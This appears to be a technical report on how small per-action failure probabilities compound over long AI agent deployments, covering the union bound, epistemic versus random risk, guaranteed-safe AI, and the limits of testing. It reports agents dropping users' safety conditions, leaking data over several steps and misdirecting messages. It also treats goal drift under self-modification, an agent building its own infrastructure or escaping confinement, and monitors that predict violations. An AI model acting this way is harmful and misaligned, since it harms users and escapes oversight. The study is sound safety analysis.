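# How small failure probabilities add up over long AI deployments, and how to bound the total

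## From the risk of one step to the risk of a whole deployment

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files, calling tools, sending messages and changing records. Evidence about their safety usually concerns single actions or short tasks. A developer might show, for example, that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one action in a million. But the people affected by the agent care whether it will ever cause that harm during its deployment. An agent may take ten thousand actions a day, and its operator may run a thousand copies for years, so a bound that looks negligible for one action can be useless for the whole deployment. Calculating the total risk from the risk per action takes mostly elementary probability, but it is easy to overestimate or underestimate the total.

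### Steps, failures and hazards

A *step* is one action by one AI system, and what counts as an action is a choice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time and changes to outside systems as different measures of a run's length. In one run it describes, an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions over 22 minutes. The damage came from the only two actions that changed anything in an outside system: renaming the account the agent was using and sending a message to the wrong colleague. A safety claim may count every action or only those that can do lasting harm, as long as the failure rate refers to the same count.

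An *episode* is a run of steps on one task, and an *instance* is one running copy of an AI system. The *deployment* is all steps of all instances over the period covered by a safety claim. A *failure* is a violation of the safety specification, which states what the system must not do. Unless the text says otherwise, *failure* here means a violation that nobody can undo. This excludes the many mistakes that agents or their users repair. An agent may recover from a task error such as a malformed tool call, but Wang and colleagues point out that an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure whatever the agent's final answer.

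Four quantities do most of the work from here on:

- The *per-step bound*, written ε, is an upper limit on the probability of failure at a single step.
- The *hazard* at step t, written h_t, is the probability that this step fails, given everything that has happened so far and given that nothing has failed yet.
- The *lifetime failure probability* is the probability of at least one failure anywhere in the deployment.
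- The *lifetime risk budget* is the largest lifetime failure probability that those responsible will accept.

### The compounding formula

Suppose that every step fails with probability exactly ε, independently of all the others. One step goes well with probability 1 − ε, and n steps all go well with probability (1 − ε)^n. The lifetime failure probability is what remains:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

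For small ε the logarithm of 1 − ε is almost exactly −ε, so (1 − ε)^n is almost exactly e^(−nε), and

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−nε)

The approximation depends only on nε, the expected number of failures. If an agent becomes ten times safer per action but acts ten times as often, its lifetime risk stays about the same.

The formula is familiar from discussions of whether agents can finish long tasks. At 99% reliability per step, Wang and colleagues note, the chance of getting every step right drops below one half at 69 steps. Safety claims involve far smaller rates and far longer runs, but the curve is the same. Take ε = 10^-6, one failure in a million actions, and one agent that takes 10,000 actions a day:

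| Running time | Actions (n) | Expected failures (nε) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 days | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 365 days | 3,650,000 | 3.65 | 97% |

At first, the risk of at least one failure grows roughly in proportion to time, so two days carry about twice the risk of one. Growth later slows because a failure is increasingly likely to have already happened, and further failures don't add to this risk.

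Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline. An agent can recover from an error and still succeed, and dependence between steps can push the chance of a clean run well above or well below the figure calculated by assuming independence. Recovery cannot help with failures that nobody can undo, but dependence still matters for them, and an agent's steps are hardly independent because they share a model, a memory and a task.

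### The union bound

There is a cruder formula that does not care about dependence. Let N be the number of failures in n steps. Whenever there is at least one failure, N is at least one, so the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected value of N. Expected values add up whether or not the events have anything to do with each other. If each step fails with probability at most ε, the expected value of N is at most nε, and therefore

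P(at least one failure) ≤ nε

This is the *union bound*. With a different limit ε_t for each step, the right-hand side becomes the sum of the ε_t.

When nε is small, the union bound is close to the formula for independent failures. At nε = 0.01, the bound gives 1% and the independent formula gives 0.995%. At nε = 1, they give 100% and 63%, and for larger nε the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible pattern of dependence between failures. The lifetime failure probability is exactly nε if a run can contain at most one failure, but only ε if all n steps fail together or not at all.

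In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) apply the bound to agents. A harness is the software layer between a model's proposed action and its execution. They prove that a suitable harness keeps the system inside a safe region as long as certain assumptions hold, such as assumptions about what the model may propose or how the tools respond. They then allow the assumptions to fail at step t with probability at most ε_t, given the history, and add up the ε_t to bound the probability that the system leaves the safe region within a fixed number of steps.

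Their caveats matter as much as the formula. The ε_t need outside justification and may not be "a frequency copied from one finite experiment". The claim covers only a finite number of steps. The union bound also covers only the events included in the sum, and a fixed flaw that the modellers left out of their assumptions does not automatically become one of them. Until somebody gives that flaw a probability, it is a mistake in the specification.

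The compounding formula also gives an upper limit on the lifetime failure probability if ε limits the hazard at every step, after every history without a failure. Each step then keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the surviving probability, so the chance of getting through n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n, without any assumption of independence. When nε is small, this limit is only trivially tighter than the union bound nε. At nε = 1, the limit on the hazard still guarantees about a 37% chance of no failure, while the union bound no longer rules out certain failure.

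### A thousand agents for three years

The rest of this report uses one example. An operator runs 1,000 agents for three years, and each agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Together they take 10 million actions a day, or about 1.1 × 10^10 over the three years. The people responsible will accept a 1% chance that any agent ever causes irreversible harm.

Suppose first that one action in a million fails. The operator should then expect ten failures a day, and nearly 11,000 over the three years if the agents keep running. The first failure comes after a million actions on average, which take this fleet 2.4 hours. If steps fail independently, the chance of a day without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. At this rate, the 1% budget covers 10,000 actions, which one agent completes in a day and the fleet completes in less than a minute and a half.

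Working backwards from the budget gives the rate that the operator needs. By the union bound it is enough to have

ε ≤ 0.01 / (1.1 × 10^10) ≈ 9 × 10^-13

or roughly one failure in 1.1 trillion actions, about a million times stricter than one in a million. Anyone who hopes that the union bound is to blame for this figure can redo the sum with the exact formula for independent steps. The permitted rate rises from 9.1 × 10^-13 to 9.2 × 10^-13.

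### When failure becomes certain

The 97% in the table is a forecast for an agent only if the agent's actual failure rate is one in a million per step. A per-step bound of one in a million is an upper limit, so the true rate may be 10^-6, 10^-15 or zero.

Suppose an agent cannot delete a certain database because it has no password and no way to get one. Its developer does not know this and has only test results that support a bound of ε = 10^-6 on the probability of deletion per action. After 100 days of 10,000 actions each, nε reaches one and the union bound no longer guarantees anything, even though the database is as safe as it was on the first day.

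Proving that failure will eventually happen requires a lower bound on the hazard. Suppose there are numbers δ_1, δ_2, … such that the hazard at each step t is at least δ_t after every history without a failure. If the sum of the δ_t grows without limit, failure eventually happens with probability one.

The proof takes a few lines. Let S_n be the probability of no failure in the first n steps, with S_0 = 1. A history that is still clean before step t stays clean through it with probability 1 − h_t, which is at most 1 − δ_t. Averaging over all clean histories gives S_t ≤ (1 − δ_t) S_(t−1), and repeating this from the first step to the nth gives

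S_n ≤ (1 − δ_1)(1 − δ_2) … (1 − δ_n) ≤ e^−(δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n)

where the last inequality uses the fact that 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). If the sum in the exponent has no limit, S_n goes to zero. Independence plays no part in the argument, which Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, restate for AI agents that overlook earlier safety instructions.

The condition on the sum is necessary because a system can have a positive hazard at every step and still have a chance of never failing. Suppose the hazard is 1/2 at the first step and halves at each step after that. These hazards add up to one, so the sequence is *summable*, meaning that its infinite sum is finite. The probability of never failing is the product (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which converges to about 0.29.

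Eventual failure can still be certain even if the hazard shrinks towards zero. If the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of surviving n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1), which cancels to 1/(n + 1) and goes to zero as n grows. If the hazards are squared, so that they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a similar cancellation shows that the survival probability never drops below one half. The system has a chance of lasting for ever only if its hazards shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

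The same holds for upper limits in general. Suppose the hazard at step t is at most ε_t, where each ε_t is below one and their sum is finite. Then the terms after some step T add up to less than one half, so by the union bound, a system that survives the first T steps has a better than even chance of never failing afterwards. The system survives those T steps with positive probability, because there are finitely many of them and none is certain to fail. The chance of never failing is therefore positive.

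For a deployment with an end date, the size of the sum of the hazards up to that date matters more than whether the sum would diverge if the agents ran forever. A constant hazard of 10^-12 per step makes failure certain in the long run, but the fleet of 1,000 agents would run for about 270 years on average before its first failure. Its chance of a failure within three years would be 1.1%, a little over the budget.

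*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an empirical study of language-model agents in production decision-making, found no model with perfect reliability per step on any non-trivial task. It concluded that every model must drop below any fixed reliability target if the task is long enough. Imperfection at every step does not imply this by itself, because the error rate could shrink fast enough to keep the total risk below 1, as in the example of halving hazards. A floor under the error rate per step would rule that out. The study does have evidence against a shrinking error rate, since average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for the errors the study counted, which were errors in carrying out tasks. But a floor under the rate of those errors does not imply a floor under the rate of irreversible harm,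 because a permission system may block harmful actions without making the agent any better at its tasks.

### Guaranteed-safe AI, and what its guarantees cover

The most ambitious plans for AI safety aim at proofs, and they must also state what period a proof covers. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such plans. A guaranteed-safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or a weaker assurance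 of a similar kind. All of these assume that the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues favor this approach because they think testing cannot give a high degree of confidence. Testers may miss a serious flaw, and the inputs a system meets over a long deployment will drift away from those in the tests. The obvious objection is that nobody can write a world model good enough for an agent operating freely in human society. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a fair reply, but the quality of the guarantee still depends on numbers that somebody has to supply.

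The formal definition does not set a time span. It defines a specification as a function that takes a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. That number can refer to one action, one day or a century, depending on how the specification is written. Dalrymple and colleagues use different units in their examples: collapse rates per decade for bridges, failures per mile for self-driving cars, and the frequency of bad events per year for rules that a society might impose.

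One footnote does give a per-step example. In it, the specification covers n steps, the verifier has proved that the policy meets the specification, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound requires the per-step limit to hold after every history in which the model has been right so far; otherwise the safe lower bound is 1 − nε. In both cases, the model's errors accumulate and weaken the guarantee as n grows, even if the proof is flawless. For the thousand agents, a world model with one error in a million steps would leave almost no guarantee after a day.

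One specification might require that the next action cause no irreversible harm, and another that no action by any instance cause such harm in three years. A verifier might certify a failure probability of at most 10^-6 for the first, or at most 1% for the second, and both certificates fit the definition. The limit on harm per action that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors have worked on belongs with the first specification.

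Neither certificate implies the other, so an operator may well want both. Adding up the per-action limit of 10^-6 over 1.1 × 10^10 actions gives about 11,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Conversely, a lifetime limit of 1% allows an agent to take a single action with a 1% chance of disaster, provided that everything else in the three years is harmless. The risk of that one action is 10,000 times the per-action limit.

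A guarantee about one action does not bound the risk of a whole deployment, even if the world model looks far ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, so the guarantee should include harm from that action that surfaces years later, but it does not cover other actions. The paper also suggests deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof is easier because it covers less time. But if the operator of the thousand agents gets a new certificate every month that bounds that month's risk at 1%, the union bound over 36 months is 36%.

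The number of steps and the rate per step do not always determine the risk of a whole deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent that can do something dangerous, such as setting up its own infrastructure, only by passing k milestones. It passes each with probability p per attempt and has B attempts in all. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it completes the chain with probability of about Bp^k. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the probability is about (Bp)^k/k!. With three milestones, a success rate of one in a thousand and 100 attempts, these probabilities are 1 in 10 million and about 1 in 6,000, even though tests of single attempts would look the same in both cases.

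## Checking whether the failures really accumulate

The 97% chance of failure within a year came from treating each action as an independent risk. An agent might fail at random, about once in a million actions. But a developer might also arrive at one in a million by being 99% sure that the agent is safe and giving a 1% chance that it has a flaw. The probability of harm from the next action can be the same in both cases, but the risks over a long deployment are very different.

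### One uncertain fact or a million gambles

Let θ be the agent's true failure rate per step, which nobody knows. If steps fail independently once θ is fixed, the chance of n clean steps is (1 − θ)^n. Someone who does not know θ has to average this over the values θ might have, weighting each by their *credence* in it, meaning their degree of belief:

P(no failure in n steps) = E[(1 − θ)^n]

The mixture formula averages (1 − θ)^n, the chance of no failures in n trials, over the possible values of the failure rate θ. Using the average rate instead, as (1 − E[θ])^n, overstates the risk. The graph of (1 − θ)^n against θ curves below the straight line between any two of its points, so its average is never lower than its value at the average θ. For a given average rate, uncertainty about θ can therefore only lower the chance of ever failing, sometimes enormously.

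Suppose the agent fails with probability 10^-4 per step if it has the suspected flaw, and never fails otherwise. A 1% credence in the flaw gives an average failure rate of 10^-6 per step. The probability of at least one failure in n steps is 0.01 × (1 − (1 − 10^-4)^n), which never exceeds 1%, however long the agent runs.

| Running time | Actions (n) | Random failures at 10^-6 per step | 1% credence in a flaw that fails at 10^-4 |
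|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1% | 0.63% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 days | 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 365 days | 3,650,000 | 97% | 1% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns. For the thousand agents over three years, it is about 11,000 if they keep running after a failure. With random failures, the operator would see close to that number. With the suspected flaw, if all the copies share it, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 1.1 million.

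Running without a failure is also evidence against a flaw. An agent with the flaw has only a 0.67% chance of getting through 50,000 steps, or five days of work, without failing. If it does, Bayes' rule cuts the credence in the flaw from 1% to about 7 × 10^-5, and the hazard of the next step falls from 10^-6 to about 7 × 10^-9. This drop comes entirely from what the observer has learned, since the agent hasn't changed. By contrast, an agent known to fail at random once in a million steps has the same hazard after 50,000 clean steps as before.

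This kind of test can easily miss rare flaws. If a flaw causes a failure only once in a billion steps, fifty thousand clean steps barely lower the 1% credence that it exists. Yet a thousand agents with this flaw would average 11 failures over three years and almost certainly have at least one. The 1% credence therefore implies about a 1% chance of failure, which uses up the whole budget.

As n grows, (1 − θ)^n goes to zero for every θ above zero, so the chance of never failing approaches the probability an observer assigns to θ being exactly zero. An observer who assigns that zero probability must expect failure eventually, even though their estimate of the hazard falls with every clean step. The hazard of 1/(t + 1) used earlier is an example, because it assumes an observer who starts out thinking every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

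### A billion self-modifications

The claim that small risks must add up to disaster appeared in online discussions of AI safety in 2012 and 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on the safety of advanced AI, applied it to a system that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Each rewrite might distort the system's goals. If every rewrite has a *conditionally independent* chance of doing so, meaning a chance that remains however well the earlier rewrites went, then over a billion rewrites the chance that at least one distorts them is close to 100%.

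Across one billion rewrites, failure is likely if the chance of failure per rewrite is more than about one in a billion. The total chance is 99.995% at 10^-8 per rewrite and 63% at 10^-9, but only 0.1% at 10^-12. Yudkowsky was therefore exaggerating when he spoke of *any* such chance, unless the series of rewrites never ends.

Yudkowsky concluded that a system might be able to prove that a rewrite preserves its goals, because early self-modification takes place on a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. A theorem is at least as trustworthy as its axioms, and a billion theorems from the same axioms need not add a billion new sources of error. In terms of the mixture formula, proofs would replace a separate risk at each rewrite with a single uncertainty about whether the axioms are right. He allowed that the eventual solution might only resemble logic and not use theorems.

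One critic replied that later versions of a system might fix bugs that the first designers missed, so nobody can assume that a bug will survive a billion rewrites. Defenders of the argument answered that the system is modifying itself. If the bug is in the code that decides what counts as a bug, the system has no reason to find it and may add more. The critic thought that a messy system could still work well enough as it learned more about its intended purpose. The defenders said that learning what its designers intended does not give the system a motive to act on it.

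Repair also reduces the total less than the critic supposed. If the system catches 99% of goal-warping errors before they do lasting damage, the chance of an uncaught error per rewrite falls a hundredfold, but it still accumulates. Repair removes the problem only if the uncaught share keeps shrinking fast enough or reaches zero.

Another participant objected that the failures could not be independent. He argued that the design either has a flaw that spoils rewrites noticeably often or does not, so ten clean rewrites make such a flaw less likely. This is the same reasoning as in the shared-flaw example, and he gave the same warning about rare flaws. He also described a case in which Yudkowsky would be right: a system that knowingly accepts a 10^-10 chance of goal drift at every rewrite because more checking would waste computing power. That system would take a new, independent risk each time,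 but the total risk over a billion rewrites would be about 10%, well short of the certain doom Yudkowsky had in mind.

A third objection was that the chances of failure might shrink over time. If they are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to just over 1%, even if the series never ends. Yudkowsky asked how the chances could fall like this if they were independent. Independent events can have any probabilities, so independence doesn't rule this out, but he was right to ask for a mechanism. He could imagine people or lesser AIs solving the system's problems for it over a long period, but he thought it implausible that the system would have either the help or the time. His opponent expected goals to become steadier as a system matured, much as China's economy went from stagnation to fairly dependable growth. Neither had evidence about actual self-modifying systems. In the same 2013 discussion,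 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested getting long-lasting guarantees from supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value never exceeds the present one.

The critics questioned whether the hazard has a fixed floor above zero, but none disputed that such a floor would make eventual failure certain.

### Fixed systems and fresh inputs

Uncertainty is *epistemic* when it concerns a settled fact, such as whether an agent contains a flaw, and *aleatory* when it concerns a random event that hasn't happened yet, such as the next roll of a die. In a later online exchange about AI risk, people disputed a calculation that gave an AI system a 5% chance of failing each month and compounded it to 95% over 60 months. A commenter pointed out that this requires the months to be independent. If the 5% is epistemic, expressing only doubt about whether the system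 is dangerous at all, the risk over five years may be hardly higher than over one month.

Risk can compound even in a system that does not behave randomly, as in an example from the same commenter. Suppose a system has exactly the right goals but is still vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs that make an otherwise sound system go wrong. Say these make up 1% of all the questions a user might ask, a figure the commenter admitted was far too high. Even if the system never changes and contains no randomness, each new question is a fresh draw from the space of questions, so the risk compounds just as it does for an agent with 99% reliability per step. Asking one harmless question repeatedly would add no risk.

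AI agents keep reading new files, web pages and messages, so even an agent that doesn't change can face new risks for as long as it runs. The mixture formula covers both uncertainty about the failure rate and randomness in which situations arrive. θ can be the fixed but unknown share of incoming situations that trigger a failure, and the exponent n is the number of new situations.

The commenter's opponent put a lot of weight on the idea that advanced AI systems will be harmless by default but have a roughly constant risk of becoming dangerous each second they are switched on, for example by breaking out of confinement or having a critical insight about the world. The commenter advised estimating the chance that the system *ever* becomes dangerous while it operates, because people have better intuitions about that than about risk per second. The opponent agreed about independence but still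 defended thinking in rates, because many systems might become dangerous eventually but not on any timescale that matters, and developers might want to run a risky system for a limited time. Also, if most of the risk lies far in the future, people can use the time before then to prepare.

The table above shows why the timing of failures matters. Cutting the run from 100 days to one day reduces the risk of random failure from 63% to 1%. With the suspected flaw, the same cut reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.63%, because most of the risk falls on the first day. A lifetime probability doesn't show when the risk occurs, and a rate per second doesn't show whether failures in different seconds share a common cause. The curve of survival against time gives both the lifetime probability and the rate at each moment.

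### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Most of the data on how agents' failures build up concerns unfinished tasks. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields, and records how long each task takes a skilled human. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which its estimated success rate is 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

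This constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must go right, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than this model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, from which the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

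In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as the task goes on. It gives a success probability of

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where t is the human time, s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and below 1 for every model tested. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but κ did not improve with them. The next month Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. He found it convincing that every model's κ was significantly below 1.

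With κ = 0.6 the hazard falls over time, but failure is still certain in the long run because (t/s)^κ grows without limit. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the falling hazard is also less reliable on short tasks. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon with a constant hazard, and less than a thousandth of it with κ = 0.6.

The data are also insufficient to determine what happens at high reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The thousand agents need failure rates about a hundred million times lower than 0.01%.

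### What repeated runs can reveal

A more basic problem with reading hazards off these curves is that each task has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. The success rate at each length is then an average over easy and hard tasks. At long lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks, so the average curve flattens as if the hazard were falling. This is the mixture formula with tasks in place of credences, and Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

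Zhao (November 2026) proved the footnote's claim in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any log-logistic curve that falls gently enough could have come from tasks with constant or even rising hazards. In one simulation, the hazard within every task was constant, yet a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for leading models.

Running each task twice and checking how often the results agree shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard and the runs are independent, both runs succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed half the time.

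Zhao uses this agreement to infer whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Let H(t) be the hazard accumulated by length t in a task of standard difficulty, and let Z be the difficulty of a particular task. One run succeeds with probability e^(−Z·H(t)), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2Z·H(t)), which is also the probability that one run succeeds at a task long enough to double H. If the hazard is constant, that task is twice as long, so succeeding twice at one hour is as likely as succeeding once at two hours. The matching length is more than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and less if it rises.

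The comparison assumes that runs of the same task are independent given its difficulty, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Interpreting H as a hazard *within* a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data cannot be used to test this last assumption, because no task in it appears at two lengths.

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. None of the main analyses found a model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard, which Zhao treats as a failure to detect a decline, not as evidence against one. For the five most capable models in the earlier release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so that faults shared by runs launched together would not create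 false agreement. In the later release, three of five such intervals also indicated a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed with human testers and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten most capable models showed a rising hazard.

The finding that hazards fall has therefore lost most of its support, and no equally well-supported finding has replaced it. Even an estimate that hazards rise could mean either that errors compound as a task goes on, or that the difficulty of longer tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. Telling these apart would require running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

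This evidence concerns failure to complete tasks, whose length is measured in minutes of human work. An agent can give up on a task without doing harm, or do harm while completing one. So even if we knew whether these failures accumulate, we would still not know the hazard of irreversible harm over three years.

### Forgotten instructions

Shen and colleagues, whose theorem on accumulating hazards came up earlier, also measured safety violations directly. They built 103 scenarios in which a user gives an agent a task with a safety condition attached. In one, the agent must back up a data file before deleting it. Later the user asks the agent to resume the task. In half the versions the user repeats the condition, and in the others the agent has to recall it from earlier. The researchers also varied whether a long, harmless conversation came in between. This gave four versions of each scenario,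 or 412 instances, and they ran each one five times per model.

After a long conversation, the GPT-5.5 agent completed the task safely with a reminder but unsafely without one in 11.5% of matched pairs. For the other six models, the rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. These failures occurred without an attacker or a malicious user.

If each resumed task carried an independent 11.5% risk, an agent would be more likely than not to have violated a condition by its sixth. The experiment tested only one resumption per run, but its results suggest that failures cluster in particular scenarios, so the risks may not be independent. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5, which allows for repeated runs of the same scenario, is 6.4% to 17.1%. That is about twice as wide as it would be if all 515 pairs were independent, and nearly as wide as one would expect if each scenario gave the same result in all five repetitions.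 The total risk may therefore grow little after an agent has done the same familiar job a few times, but it would keep growing if the agent kept meeting new situations.

The theorem in the same paper requires the chance of failing next to stay above a fixed positive minimum after every history without a failure, and an average over 103 scenarios cannot establish that minimum. Shen and colleagues say that eventual failure is not necessarily certain if someone resets the conversation or repeats the condition.

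They also built STAR-Guard, which has two layers. In the first, a language model stores any safety condition the user states as a rule, and the guard adds that rule back to the request when a related task comes up later. In the second, a conventional program checks each proposed action against the active rules. It blocks forbidden actions and can carry out a missing precaution, such as the backup, before letting an action through. With the guard, GPT-5.5 had no such violations in 515 pairs, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76% to 94%. Four of the seven models still had violations, at rates from 0.2% to 3.3%.

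Finding no failures in 515 pairs is weak evidence about long deployments. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, about 60% of such experiments would still find none. The guard formally guarantees that no action goes ahead unless it satisfies every active rule that applies to it. This guarantee depends on the language model having detected the condition, written the rule correctly and identified the later task as related.

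These errors would add up differently over a long run. The guard writes the rule once, so a mistake there affects every later task under that condition. But it has to recognise related tasks each time, so every new task adds another chance of missing one. With one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the guarded agent failed in exactly two of the 103 scenarios in each of the five repetitions, which would be consistent with the guard mishandling the same two scenarios every time.

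### A model in which every agent fails

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied harm that develops over several steps. For example, an agent may read customer records, save them to a file and then email a summary outside the company. Each action can look reasonable alone, even though the sequence leaks data. The researchers recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. After each step, they rated the situation as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated, based on the data and tools the agent had used and whether its actions were reversible.

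They then fitted a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next step's probabilities depend only on the present state. In this model, a mild situation has a 13% chance of becoming a violation at the next step, and an elevated or critical one has a 7% chance. The model gives a 100% chance of eventual violation from every starting state.

That figure follows from the model's design. In the fitted chain, the risk level never goes down, and every level below "violated" has a positive chance of leading upwards. Nothing leads out of "violated", so an agent that runs forever is certain to end up there. The chain also applies the same probabilities at step one million as at step five, although the longest recorded run had only 25 steps. In effect, the model assumes that the hazard never falls below some positive minimum, which critics of the self-modification argument had disputed. Dhodapkar and Pishori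 acknowledge that the certainty follows from their design, and they concentrate on short horizons because real agents finish their tasks and stop.

Over short horizons, violation rates vary widely by task. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs did. The rating method may have inflated the figure for communication tasks, because it can detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the data first.

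Pooling these tasks produces the same kind of illusion as in METR's curves. In the pooled chain, a mild situation has a 46% chance of becoming a violation within five steps, while a critical one has only a 30% chance. This is largely because mild situations come disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended badly, while critical ones come from every category. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that only the present state matters. Mixing task types would be enough to cause that, since an agent's earlier steps indicate what kind of task it is doing.

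Dhodapkar and Pishori used separate chains for each type of task to build a monitor that warns of coming violations. On 72 runs held back for testing, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. But in this experiment, the type of task alone predicted violations about as well as monitoring what the agent did. Flagging every communication and data-handling task at the outset would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set of 357 runs, with false alarms on 12% of the safe ones.

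## Estimating a failure rate too small to observe

The agents in these experiments failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. A fleet that meets a 1% budget over 11 billion actions will almost certainly not fail in any test its operator can practically run, so the operator has to estimate the failure rate from a record with no failures.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent has taken n actions in testing and none of them failed. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, such a record has probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, a 95% confidence limit excludes every p that would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains solves

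(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p

p ≈ 3/n

A million actions without a failure therefore support only the claim that the agent fails less than three times in a million. With one failure in the million, the limit would be 4.7 in a million. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n actions without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that the agent's rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

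The thousand agents need a failure rate of 9 × 10^-13, which would take about 3.3 × 10^12 clean actions to support, or some 900 years of the fleet's own operation. For a deployment of any length, keeping the total risk of its N actions below 1% requires a rate of 0.01/N, and 3/n is that low only if n is at least 300 times N. Even a one-week deployment would need nearly six years of clean testing by the same fleet.

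Agents that meet the required failure rate would often fail this test too. An agent exactly at that rate would pass only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate 1/58 of the required one.

Software engineers ran into this limit long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

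Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the required testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if testers could try an input every tenth of a second. An operator could run agents in simulation on many machines. But a person or program must also judge whether each action was harmful, and at a tenth of a cent per action, judging 3.3 trillion simulated actions would cost $3.3 billion.

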